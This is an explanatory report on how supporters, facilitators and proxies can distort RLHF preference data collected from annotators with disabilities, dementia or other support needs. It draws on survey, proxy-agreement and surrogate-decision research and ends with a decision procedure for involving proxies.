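# How Helpers and Proxies Shape Preference Data from Annotators Who Need Support

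## Preference data and the people who help collect it

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI outputs a person judged better. Developers use them to train and evaluate chatbots and other AI systems, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotator is the person whose judgement the data should record. Most annotators read two answers on a screen and click the one they prefer, but some need another person to do part of this for them. A man who has lost some of his language after a stroke may understand the answers only when someone reads them to him, and a woman with advanced dementia may have a daughter who chooses for her.

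A helper is anyone or anything that comes between the annotator and the recorded answer, and that answer may be partly or wholly the helper's own. The helper effect is the difference between the answer recorded with a given helper and the answer the annotator would have given without that helper's influence. For an annotator who cannot answer without help, the useful comparison is with the answer they would give through a helper who assists without influencing the choice.

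### From one choice to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic RLHF method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to fit a reward model, which scores any output numerically. Finally, they train the language model further to produce higher-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. RLHF is now one stage in a longer training process, and AI systems supply many of the judgements that once came only from people. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the preference data, so flaws in the data still carry over to the language model.

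Suppose the prompt is a question about getting a refund on a train ticket. Answer A is short; answer B is long and lists the exceptions. The annotator prefers A, and the dataset gains one row: the prompt, the two answers and the choice. The reward model should now give the answers scores, r(A) and r(B), that make this choice likely. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

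P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. It gives A a 50% chance of being chosen when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, and 88% when A is two points ahead. For each row, the fitting procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the recorded choice, and adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. If A is already one point ahead, the loss is 0.31 when the row records A and 1.31 when it records B, and the fitting procedure pushes the gap nearly three times as strongly for B. An unexpected row therefore moves the scores more than an expected one, whether the annotator had unusual taste or the person holding the tablet tapped the wrong button.

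Those two cases look the same in an ordinary row of preference data. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write that researchers can typically see the prompts, the candidate answers and the choice, often with a time stamp and sometimes with an identifier for the rater. Workload, breaks and what the rater saw earlier are usually missing. The paper is about stress among raters, but it describes a preference label as "a situated record of comparative judgment", and a helper in the room is as much a part of the situation as fatigue.

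How much a substituted answer matters depends on why the developer asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers, or hold some authority over the system's behaviour as representatives of the population. A support worker who knows the designers' guidelines could stand in for an annotator in the first role with little loss, and might even do better on questions of fact. But a project that recruits people with intellectual disabilities to learn what they prefer has little use for their support workers' preferences. Substitution is worse still when annotators hold authority, because it takes away a say that belonged to them.

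### Kinds of helper

A supporter explains, reads aloud, encourages or records while the annotator chooses. A facilitator touches the annotator, holds the letterboard or keyboard, or prompts while the annotator points or types. Controlled tests of facilitated communication, one such technique, showed that messages came from the facilitators. A proxy answers in the annotator's place. An interviewer asks the questions for the project and may also act as a supporter. A helper can also be software, such as a screen reader or a language model that rewrites the annotator's words before storing them.

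The terms supporter, facilitator and proxy describe what someone is doing at a given moment. A mother may read two answers to her son as a supporter, steady his wrist as a facilitator while he points, then say that he always likes the short ones and tap A herself as a proxy. All of this can happen within one comparison, and a form with only a "parent present" box would not record most of it.

Some preference data already comes from something close to proxy answering. For *CAREBench*, a child-safety test for chatbots, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 30 parents and a clinical psychologist to judge answers from the perspective of the population at risk. Parents also chose between pairs of answers. On 120 comparisons that two parents judged separately, they disagreed 29.2% of the time. They picked opposite winners in 17.5% of the comparisons, and the other disagreements involved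 a tie. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) took its overall child-safety preferences from one parent, one expecting parent and one non-parent. Neither set of preferences came from children, so neither can be used to measure how far the adults' choices differ from the ones children would make, though adults may well be the right judges of what is safe for a child.

Disabled people have more often supplied data than judged it. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) describes collections of disabled people's speech, signing and photographs that were labelled mostly by outsiders. In the largest English dataset of stuttered speech, researchers who stutter later changed the labels on more than a quarter of the 2,621 clips they re-examined. The labels classified sounds, not preferences, but the changes give some idea of how much the judgements of outsiders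 and insiders can differ.

### Who counts as a vulnerable annotator

A vulnerable annotator needs support to understand, decide or respond, or depends on the people around them, so that others can easily sway their answers. An adult with an intellectual disability may follow short, plain sentences but lose track of a 300-word answer, and may have learned that it is safest to agree with staff. A person with dementia may forget answer A by the end of answer B, or may manage the task in the morning but not after lunch. Aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke, can cause someone with a firm preference to say the wrong word, even "yes" for "no". A nonspeaking autistic person may type alone on a tablet, or may use a letter board held by a facilitator. A child who fully understands both answers may still look at a parent's face before choosing.

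A diagnosis alone does not show what help an annotator needs or how vulnerable they are to pressure from a helper. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied how ten adults with paralysis could state their preferences about an assistive robot. On a standard scale of independence, the participants averaged 48.1 out of 91 points for movement and 33.9 out of 35 for cognition. They needed help with responding but hardly any with judging. A care-home resident with no cognitive impairment is vulnerable while comparing two answers to the question "How do I complain about my carer?" if that carer is holding the tablet. Most of the pressure would go if a stranger held the tablet or the question were about soup. Badly built software can also make an annotator dependent on a helper. A blind annotator who works alone with a screen reader may need a colleague to read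 the answers aloud after an update breaks it.

### The four steps of an answer

Before an answer reaches the dataset, the annotator must understand the options, form a preference and express it, and someone or something must record it. A helper can assist with or take over any of these steps.

| Step | The helper assists | The helper replaces the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the options | Reads both answers aloud; explains a hard word | Summarises the answers, so that the annotator compares two summaries |
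| Forming a preference | Allows time; repeats an answer on request | Says which answer is better and waits for a nod |
| Expressing it | Holds up two cards to point at | Steers the hand, or infers a choice from a glance |
| Recording it | Taps the option the annotator named | Enters "they're both fine" as a win for A |

Reading answers aloud to annotators may change which ones they prefer. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had one group of American adults read pairs of chatbot answers while another group heard the same words in a synthetic voice. With about nine raters per answer in each group, the two groups favoured the same answer on 53 of 100 prompts, roughly the rate expected by chance. Some of the disagreement came from closely rated pairs, since agreement rose as the gap in ratings widened. Both groups also rated an answer more favourably when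 it came second. The experiment did not test human readers, who add their own tone, pace and emphasis and decide which answer to read last.

Help with forming a preference is the hardest kind of help to distinguish from influence. RLHF assumes that the annotator holds a preference and that the task captures it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from decades of behavioural research that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are salient, and that some have no preference but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A supporter who asks "Do you want the one with more detail?" makes detail salient. If a different supporter would have asked about tone, and the annotator would then have chosen the other answer, the recorded choice depends partly on which supporter was working. This is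 so even if the preference is the annotator's own, as opinions formed in conversation can be.

Annotators without disabilities can be steered in the same way. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed people's preferences between two routes for a simulated vehicle by showing them extra figures, by training them and, in some settings, just by rewording the question. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that when a language model was the helper, its suggestions shifted crowdworkers' labels towards its own on a deliberately ambiguous task.

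At the expression step, the difficulty is often exhaustion. Shankar and Ding gave participants 153 pairwise comparisons of robot behaviour, of which they completed about 41 within the 30-minute limit. An annotator this tired has good reason to let a helper finish the set. The researchers reduced the workload by letting people comment freely in speech or text and using a language model, instead of the participants, to record the preferences from those comments.

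Recording an annotator's answer also involves judgement. Some projects use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Others, as Lambert notes, have used eight points, which leaves no room for a tie. Developers have commonly reduced either scale to A or B before training. If an annotator shrugs, a helper using the eight-point scale has to pick a side or ask again, and asking again may suggest that the shrug was a wrong answer.

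### A project with 200 annotators

In a hypothetical project, 200 vulnerable annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers. Ten supporters each help 20 annotators by reading aloud, explaining and entering choices. Proxies, mostly relatives and care workers, make some of the choices.

Survey researchers have used a similar arrangement. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) reports on fieldwork with 315 women in rural India, in which 21 local volunteers each assisted 15 women by reading the questions word for word and writing down the replies. Each volunteer used only one of the survey formats being compared, so a difference between formats could partly be a difference between volunteers. The hypothetical project would have a similar problem if each supporter worked in a single care home, because a preference for short answers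 in one home might come from the residents or from the supporter.

Suppose all 200 annotators see the refund question, and 120 of them would choose the short answer, A, if nobody swayed them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 60% share gives a score gap of 0.41. One supporter who nudges four of their 20 annotators from B to A raises the share to 62% and the gap to 0.49. If all ten supporters do this, the share reaches 80% and the gap 1.39, more than three times what it would be without their influence. If five supporters nudge towards A and five towards B, the errors cancel.

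Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, writing about stressed raters, point out that independent errors scattered around the true preference average out as labels accumulate, while errors in the same direction do not. They have a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no measurements yet. Their point about averaging, however, applies whatever causes the errors. Ten supporters who share an employer, a training day and an idea of a good answer may well skew labels in the same direction.

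### What kind of evidence exists

Searches of arXiv, the preprint server where much machine-learning research first appears, found no study measuring how a human helper affects language-model preference labels. Medical or disability journals may have published one. For now, the useful evidence comes mostly from survey methodology, disability research, comparisons of proxies with the people they speak for, and experiments on facilitated communication.

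There are good grounds for applying survey research to preference data. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgements. They find that current practice falls short of established survey standards on such basics as defining the population. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) apply survey research's model of error to labelling. They divide the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator and the temporary circumstances of the session. Their model has no separate term for a helper. It would
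 count the influence of a helper who always sits with the same annotator as one of that annotator's tendencies, and the influence of an occasional helper as a circumstance of the session.

The evidence from surveys and interviews is only indirect. A survey question usually asks about the respondent's own life or opinions in a sentence or two, whereas a comparison asks someone to hold two long texts in mind, so a helper has more to explain. The tendency to say yes in interviews has no exact counterpart when the choices are A and B, although a tendency to repeat the last option heard might distort the data in a similar way. Proxies in health surveys often report things they have seen, such as whether a person can climb stairs, but they have far less to observe when judging which chatbot answers a person would prefer.

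An error in preference data can also grow after collection, whereas an error of three percentage points in a survey stays three points in the published table. RLHF trains the language model against scores fitted to annotators' answers, and that training can enlarge a flaw in the scores. Nobody has yet measured how much it enlarges a flaw that began with a helper.

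## Deciding whether the annotator or a proxy should answer

When annotators answer alone, a helper's preferences can't influence their answers, but a project that accepted only unaided answers would lose many of the people it set out to hear from. Some of them can answer with a supporter's help, and others would need a proxy to answer for them. The right arrangement can change from one comparison to the next. For example, a man with an intellectual disability may be able to choose between two photographs alone, need a supporter to read him two short paragraphs, and be unable to compare two pages of legal advice even with a patient explanation.

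### Unaided, supported and proxy answers

When an annotator answers without help, the answer can only be their own. It can also be private, which matters when a care-home resident is judging answers about care homes. But an annotator who cannot follow the task may tap something anyway. If they choose the shorter answer because the longer one was too hard, the data will look the same as if they liked short answers. Berástegui, Santos and Suárez (2021) describe a milder version of this problem in *The reporters' agreement in assessing the quality of life of young people*. Students with intellectual disabilities filled in a questionnaire as a group, with a researcher there to explain the questions, and still left enough blanks that Berástegui and colleagues recommend individual interviews where possible.

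A supported answer is still the annotator's as long as the supporter leaves the choice to them. Good support also lets more people answer. For *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life*, researchers translated a standard questionnaire into easy sign language for deaf adults with intellectual disabilities. Interviewers judged that 61% of those who took part twice understood it well, and the answers were reasonably stable between the two occasions. The adults' ratings also correlated with their scores on a second questionnaire, while none of three sets of proxy ratings did. This comparison somewhat favours the adults, because the scores on the second questionnaire also came from them.

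There is also a rights argument for letting annotators answer for themselves. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and obliges states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Lawyers call this supported decision-making, in which the person decides and others help them understand, weigh and communicate the decision. The UN committee that monitors the convention argued in 2014 that such support should replace systems in which a guardian decides. Australia, however, ratified the convention with a declaration that it still allows others to decide for a person as a last resort, subject to safeguards.

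Article 12 is about legal capacity, so it applies directly to agreeing to take part, but only by analogy to choosing between two answers about train tickets. The analogy is strongest when a project wants annotators to have some authority over how an AI system behaves. Article 12 also calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence.

The case for a proxy answer is strongest when the annotator cannot choose even with good support. A daughter may have decades of evidence about what her mother finds patronising, and without the daughter's answers the mother would be missing from the data. The case is weak when the annotator could answer but would take an hour, because the project would lose the annotator's own preference just to shorten the session.

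### Consent

Agreeing to take part is a different decision from choosing A or B. A woman may clearly show which of two synthetic voices she likes without understanding that a company will use her choice to train a product, or that deleting the choice later will not undo the training.

The law in England and Wales treats capacity as specific to each decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Nobody may conclude this before taking all practicable steps to help them decide. Where an adult cannot consent to research, the researchers must ask someone who knows the person what the person would want, and must withdraw the person if they appear to object. This adviser does not consent for the person. Other countries have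 different rules. In *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor*, Ballard and Chapman (2026) reviewed 31 studies of adults with severe or profound intellectual disabilities and noted practices that UK law would not permit, such as parents consenting for their adult children.

The order of recruitment also matters. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* (Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues, 2024) studied 63 residents of ten Australian care homes and one relative of each. The homes identified residents who were likely to qualify and gave them information sheets. Researchers then went through the consent process in person with those who were willing, and managers looked for a family member to act as proxy only after that. This kept relatives from volunteering the residents, though the homes still controlled who heard about the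 study.

An annotator who is happy to take part may not want a sister or a particular care worker guessing at their opinions, so consent to a proxy needs its own question. "Who could answer for you if you were tired: Maria, Tom or nobody?" gives better evidence than "Is it all right if Maria answers?", because a person can say yes to the second question without agreeing to it.

### How closely proxies match the people they speak for

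To measure how well proxies do, researchers usually give the same questionnaire to a person and to someone who knows them. Most of this work concerns quality of life, with questions about health, friendships, money and control over one's own decisions. *Self and proxy rating of quality of life in adults with intellectual disabilities* (Schmidt, Power and colleagues, 2010), which reports results from the DISQOL study, compared ratings from 614 adults at six international centres with ratings from 874 proxies, some relatives and some professional carers. The two sets of ratings were moderately associated in all five areas of the questionnaire. However, average scores differed on most items, and the adults generally rated their lives higher than the proxies did. The two factors that contributed most to the differences were the person's level of disability and how well the proxy knew them.

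The results were worse in MEMENTA, a German study of mental health care. Koch, Vogel and colleagues (2015), in *Proxy and self-reported quality of life in adults with intellectual disabilities*, compared 102 adults' ratings of their own quality of life with ratings by staff from their sheltered workplaces and housing. Both groups of staff gave lower ratings than the adults, and agreement was mostly poor. Unmet needs and psychotropic medication were the strongest predictors of a low self-rating, while psychiatric symptoms, problem behaviour and medication were the strongest predictors of a low staff rating. Staff may have been partly rating how hard a person was to support.

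Other studies are more encouraging about proxies. McVilly, Burton-Smith and Davidson (2000), in *Concurrence between subject and proxy ratings of quality of life for people*, paired 78 non-disabled people with a parent or sibling, and 24 adults with mild intellectual disabilities with a parent or support worker. They found high agreement and hardly any overall bias in both groups, which they credit to their standardised questionnaire. However, 24 pairs is a small sample, and people with mild disabilities are probably the easiest to speak for. Stancliffe (1999), in *Proxy respondents and the reliability of the Quality of Life Questionnaire*, asked 63 adults with intellectual disabilities and their community living staff about the adults' empowerment. The two sets of ratings correlated substantially, and their average totals did not differ significantly. But Stancliffe still concluded that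 the staff's answers were no substitute for the adults' own.

The figures from Berástegui and colleagues show why that caution is sensible. The study gave a questionnaire to 119 students on a university programme in Madrid, whose average age was 21, and to one relative of each, usually a parent. It had 72 questions, each scored from 1 to 4. The students' totals averaged 235.8 and the relatives' 238.6, a difference small enough to be chance. But a relative's total was often a poor guide to the individual student's. The intraclass correlation, an agreement coefficient on which 1 means identical scores, was only 0.29.

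Differences on individual topics also partly cancelled out in the total. The students rated their self-determination, personal development and relationships higher than their relatives did, but gave lower ratings to their physical well-being, their material well-being and how well their rights were respected. A parent choosing between chatbot answers about housing rights might therefore misjudge what a son would find useful, even if the parent did well across a broad mix of topics.

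#### Which way proxies err

Like most of these studies, a summary of the wider literature by PSSRU, a British social care research unit, reports that proxies tend to rate people's quality of life lower than the people themselves do, although some studies find no difference. This tendency holds only on average. *Quality of Life in Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* (Jacinto, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023), a small Portuguese study, found that two thirds of participants had a higher total score than their proxy gave them, one third had a lower one, and no pair had the same total.

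Whether proxies overestimate or underestimate can also depend on what the question is about. *Proxy Reliability* (Andresen, Vahle and Lollar, 2001) compared disabled people's answers with those of their chosen proxies in 131 sets of interviews. The proxies tended to overestimate impairment but consistently underestimated pain. *Staff:staff and staff:client reliability* (Rapley, Ridgway and Beyer, 1998), a small study, found that staff overestimated how independent and autonomous their clients were. Independence was also the main point of disagreement in the systematic review *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, where younger adults in particular felt that caregivers held them back. A proxy's answers about someone's independence should be treated with particular caution, because the proxy is often one of the people who limit it.

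#### Observable facts and inner states

Proxies' answers match self-reports best on things the proxies can observe. *Agreement between self reports and proxy reports of quality of life* (1995) compared the answers of 292 people with epilepsy with those of proxies they had named. Correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 across 17 scales, with good agreement on directly observable functioning and relatively poor agreement on more subjective matters. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that residents and relatives agreed most closely on mobility, but the same relatives did badly on residents' activities, which are also fairly visible.

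A proxy cannot directly observe which of two chatbot answers a person prefers, and the closest thing they can observe is the person's habits. They may know that the person stops reading long messages halfway through, or asks for the reason behind every instruction. Such habits are some evidence about which answer the person would choose, but they offer little help when the two answers differ mainly in tone.

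Proxies usually give lower scores than the people they answer for, but this does not by itself distort preference data. If a mother rates every answer two points lower than her son would, she still picks the same one, because the choice depends only on the gap between the scores. The data become less accurate when she marks down one kind of answer, such as frank ones, more than another.

### Why correlation does not establish agreement

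Suppose one support worker acts as proxy for five annotators. Each annotator scores a short answer against a long one, from −5 (the long answer is much better) to +5 (the short answer is much better), and the support worker predicts each score.

| Annotator | Own score | Proxy's score | Own choice | Proxy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −2 | Short | Long |
| Ben | +2 | −1 | Short | Long |
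| Carla | +3 | 0 | Short | Tie |
| Dev | +4 | +1 | Short | Short |
| Ella | +5 | +2 | Short | Short |

The support worker puts the five people in the right order but scores each of them three points too low. The ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores is exactly 1, because correlation ignores a constant difference. All five annotators prefer the short answer, but the proxy data contain two votes for each answer and one tie, so the support worker gets only two of the five choices right.

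The concordance correlation coefficient, which Hutchinson and colleagues used, takes the difference into account:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of own scores + variance of proxy's scores + (difference in means)²)

In the example, both variances and the covariance are 2 and the means differ by 3, so the concordance is 4 / (2 + 2 + 9), or 0.31. High correlations in the literature therefore don't establish that self-reported and proxy scores agree. In *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults*, Burke, Deffew and colleagues (2022) studied an Irish sample of adults with intellectual disabilities and found correlations between self-reported and observer scores of 0.80 for the total and 0.91 for independence. They still advise keeping the two scores separate and interviewing the person wherever possible.

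Counting matched choices has a different flaw. If 90 of 100 annotators prefer the short answer, a proxy who always says "short" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about anyone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the proxy who always says "short", observed and expected agreement are both 0.9, so kappa is zero. A project that reports how often its proxies matched its annotators should therefore also report how often always choosing the most common answer would have matched them.

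### Relatives or staff

Several studies suggest that relatives make better proxies. Andresen and colleagues compared proxies' answers on a physical functioning scale with the disabled person's own, and found intraclass correlations of 0.68 for relatives, 0.51 for friends and 0.40 for healthcare proxies. *Relationship between self-report and proxy ratings* (Claes, Vandevelde and colleagues, 2012) found some differences between the ratings of people with intellectual disabilities and those of their support staff, but no significant differences between people's own ratings and their families'. However, Berástegui and colleagues cite a Portuguese study in which professionals' answers were closer to the person's own than families' answers were, and McVilly and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the proxy was a relative who lived with the person or a support worker who did not.

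Berástegui and colleagues think that closeness and daily contact explain more than the type of relationship, which would account for much of the conflict. Relatives do not always have this contact. In Hutchinson's study, 11 of the 63 relatives had rarely or never visited in the previous six months. But closeness can also cause problems. Ballard and Chapman report that some parents of adults with profound disabilities struggled to separate their child's quality of life from their own.

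For preference data, it helps if the proxy has seen the annotator read, ask questions and use a phone or computer. A job coach who sits beside someone at a screen twice a week may know more about this than a brother who visits every day. The choice of proxy also depends on the subject of the comparison. The job coach is a poor choice for comparisons about leaving a job, and the brother is a poor choice for comparisons about managing one's own money if he currently manages the annotator's money.

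### How well proxies predict choices

Medical research on surrogates, the people who decide for patients who cannot, comes closer to preference data because participants make choices instead of giving ratings. Doctors generally ask a surrogate to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to patients who can still make their own decisions, ask what treatment they would want, and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired responses. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

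Written instructions did not make proxies more accurate either. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, ran a randomised trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group did this without seeing an advance directive. Four other groups first read a directive in which the patient had set out either wishes for particular scenarios or more general values, and two of these groups also discussed it with the patient. None of the four predicted significantly better than the first group for any scenario or treatment. Discussion did make surrogates seem to understand the patient better when the patient had no earlier directive. A proxy's confidence, or the annotator's confidence in the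 proxy, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

Few people have practice in choosing life support for someone else, but a proxy may have watched the annotator react to hundreds of messages. A proxy could also practice on short comparisons by predicting 20 choices, seeing which were wrong and trying again, which the trial did not test. The 68% figure is therefore a reason for caution about proxies, but not an estimate of how well they would predict choices between chatbot answers.

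Even unbiased errors of that size would matter. In the hypothetical project, 120 of the 200 annotators would choose the short answer about the refund. Suppose proxies answered for all 200 and were right 68% of the time, whichever answer the annotator preferred. They would correctly record the short answer for about 82 of those 120 people and wrongly record it for about 26 of the other 80, a total of 107 after rounding. The share choosing the short answer would fall from 60% to 54%, and the Bradley-Terry score gap from 0.41 to 0.14. Although the proxies favour neither answer, their mistakes do not cancel, because they misrecord more people from the larger group. Collecting more proxy answers of the same quality would make the estimate of the preference more precise but would not correct the weakening.

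#### Staff predictions and direct tests

Some people who cannot answer questions can still show what they like. *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers* (1992) describes a procedure from 1985 in which researchers repeatedly present objects or experiences to a person with profound disabilities and record which ones the person approaches. Spevak (2008) lists other signs researchers have used, including pointing, looking, smiling and laughing, but notes that few studies have involved people who can barely move.

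Green and colleagues (1988) compared staff opinions with the results of tests of this kind and found that they did not match. Green and colleagues (1991) found the same mismatch in people with profound multiple disabilities, and then checked which results could be trusted. Items that the tests ranked highly were likely to work as rewards in training, while the others did not. The tests therefore predicted something about how the person later behaved, which most questionnaire studies cannot show for either the person's answers or the proxy's. Caregivers' opinions did sometimes improve the choice of items to test.

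That suggests that someone who knows the annotator well can propose what to compare, and the annotator can do the choosing. The method suits outputs that a person can experience directly, such as two synthetic voices, pictures or pieces of music. Reaching towards one of two printed paragraphs would show very little about what the paragraphs meant to the person.

### What would this person choose, and what is best for them?

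Suppose a care-home resident asks a chatbot whether he can have a beer with his tablets. Answer A explains the risk and suggests asking the pharmacist about his medicine. Answer B tells him not to drink. His daughter may be sure that he would choose A but that B is better for him. If the form asks only "Which answer is better?", nobody can tell which belief she recorded.

Asking the daughter "What would he choose?" calls for substituted judgement, whereas "What is best for him?" calls for a judgement of his interests, which she could make well without knowing his tastes. The UN committee makes a similar distinction in its comment on Article 12. When serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, the committee calls for the best interpretation of their will and preferences instead of a decision about their best interests. A project studying which answers are safe may have good reason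 to ask the daughter what is best, but it should then count her as the annotator.

Hutchinson and colleagues tested how much the wording of the question matters. Relatives first rated the resident's quality of life as they saw it, and later chose the answers they thought the resident would give. Concordance with the residents' own scores was 0.51 for the relatives' own views and 0.56 for their predictions. The improvement is small for a study of this size, and every relative answered in the same order. Predicting the resident's answers also didn't make relatives less pessimistic. On a scale where 1 is full quality of life, residents' own scores averaged 0.77, relatives' own views 0.67 and their predictions 0.64.

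Asking relatives to predict the person's answers came closer to those answers on emotional well-being, independence and social connections, while asking for the relatives' own view came closer on mobility, pain and activities. A preference between two answers is more like the first three topics, which are subjective, so "Which would he choose?" is the better wording when the goal is to learn the annotator's preference. However, this wording is unlikely to make a poor proxy a good one.

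### People who never answer for themselves

Every accuracy figure above comes from comparing a proxy's answer with the person's own, so none of them covers people who never give an interpretable answer. The studies also include few or none of the people for whom projects most need proxies. Hutchinson and colleagues excluded residents with severe cognitive impairment because they could not consent, and the relatives in Berástegui's study described fewer than one student in ten as having a severe or profound disability. These studies cannot show whether proxies do worse for people with greater needs, or better because years of close care have taught them to read small signs.

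A second proxy does not solve the problem. Two care workers may agree because they both know the person well, or because they work together and share the same assumptions about the person. Ballard and Chapman found that carers who knew someone very well tended to rate their quality of life higher than professionals who seldom saw them, and that ratings were generally poor where the researchers acted as proxies. They conclude that there is no basis for calling any group of proxies more accurate than another. Physical measurements are also ambiguous, since a raised heart rate can mean pain, excitement or distress. A language model that predicted the person's choices would not solve the problem either.

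Comparing annotators who have proxies with those who answer for themselves will not reveal the proxies' influence. Stancliffe made the general point in *Proxy respondents and quality of life* (2000) that the people in two such groups also differ from each other, so the effect of who answers can't be separated from the effect of those differences. If annotators with proxies appear to prefer more cautious answers, they may prefer caution themselves because they have greater needs, or their proxies may prefer it for them.

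Refusing all proxy answers, as a strict project might, would exclude the people with the greatest needs. Carers will use chatbots to plan those people's meals, outings and medical appointments whether or not anyone collected data about them. If a model is trained only on people who can answer for themselves, it will reflect only their preferences. Refusing proxies also discards what carers know. In the studies that Ballard and Chapman reviewed, carers' intuitive understanding of a person was widely seen as essential to making that person's needs known.

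But storing a proxy's answer as the annotator's own can also silence the annotator, and less visibly, because the dataset then appears to include them. It is better to collect the proxy's answer and label it as a prediction of the annotator's preference. Developers can then see whom the data represent directly, whom through a proxy, and whom not at all.

### A decision procedure

The steps below apply separately to each annotator and each type of comparison, because someone who needs a proxy to compare long texts may not need one to compare voices or pictures.

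1. **Decide whose judgement the project needs.** If it wants to know what an annotator prefers, continue. If it wants to know what is safe or suitable for that person, recruit relatives, staff or clinicians as annotators in their own right.

2. **Settle consent before choosing a proxy.** Explain in a form the annotator can follow what the task is and how the developer will use the answers. Ask separately who may help and who may answer. If the annotator cannot consent, follow the local law, and stop if they turn away, push the tablet aside or become distressed.

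3. **Let the annotator try alone.** Begin with a few easy practice comparisons, and do not rule anyone out on a diagnosis. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a study in which care-home residents could reliably answer a quality-of-life questionnaire if they scored at least 17 out of 30 on a common test of cognition, which many people with dementia do.

4. **Add support for whatever went wrong.** An annotator who could not read the answers needs a reader, and one who could not tap the screen needs another way to respond. Neither needs someone to suggest which answer is better. If the annotator is tired, continue another day before turning to a proxy.

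5. **Look for a choice in behaviour.** If the annotator cannot answer questions, consider whether they could experience both outputs directly and show a consistent preference. Ask people who know them what is worth comparing.

6. **Use a proxy only for what remains.** Pick someone with recent, frequent contact and no stake in the subject. Ask "Which would this person choose?", and allow "I don't know". If the project also wants the proxy's view of what is best, ask that as a separate question and store it separately. When the proxy does not know, leave the comparison blank.

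7. **Collect both answers wherever possible.** When an annotator can answer, have the proxy predict some of the same choices without seeing or hearing the annotator's. In the project with 200 annotators, 30 people who answer with support could each provide ten such comparisons, or 300 double answers. If the proxies matched 70% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, and somewhat more because one pair's answers tend to resemble each other. Keep both answers even when they agree, and never let the proxy's overwrite the annotator's. Whether to pool them is a later decision, and the match rate describes only proxies for people who can answer.

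## Choosing, briefing and observing the helper

A helper in the room can change an annotator's choice without telling them which response to pick. The annotator may guess what the helper wants to hear or answer a question the helper has made easier, and the helper may write down something the annotator did not quite say.

Survey researchers call these influences interviewer effects. West and Blom (2017), in *Explaining interviewer effects*, trace them through every stage of a survey, from finding and recruiting participants to asking the questions and processing the replies. A supporter could therefore skew a dataset before the first comparison, for example by inviting the more talkative residents of a care home and passing over those who take longer.

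Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020) report in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* that differences between interviewers typically account for less than 2% of the variation in answers to a survey question, though for some questions the figure reaches 20% or more. Two studies they describe give reason to expect larger effects with vulnerable annotators, because preference data involve long texts and many of these annotators have had little schooling. The first, which covered over 100 outcomes from a US health survey, found that interviewers had more effect on questions that were longer, harder to read or about complex topics, and that interviewers who went through the questions quickly had larger effects. The second, which used 14 questions from the European Social Survey, found larger effects among people with less education.

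### Who the helper is

An annotator usually notices a supporter's age, sex and race before the supporter reads anything out. These traits matter most when the question touches on them. *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* (2010), a research review, found that an interviewer's race, ethnicity or gender was most likely to affect answers about attitudes to such groups and about sensitive behaviour such as drug use. A woman comparing two answers about sexism at work might choose differently in front of a male supporter, out of politeness or caution, but his sex is less likely to affect her choice between two answers about a train refund.

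The review found little evidence that matching annotators with supporters of the same sex or ethnic group makes answers more valid. Matching by sex also makes it harder to tell whether a difference between women's and men's preferences comes from the annotators or from their supporters. An annotator who asks for a female supporter should get one, but there is little reason to match everyone else.

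A project also cannot screen out influential helpers when it hires them. Blom and Korbmacher (2013), in *Measuring Interviewer Characteristics Pertinent to Social Surveys*, note that interviewer effects occur in every kind of interviewer-led survey, but researchers have struggled to identify which characteristics explain them. How a helper behaves in a recorded practice session is probably a better guide to their influence than their age or background.

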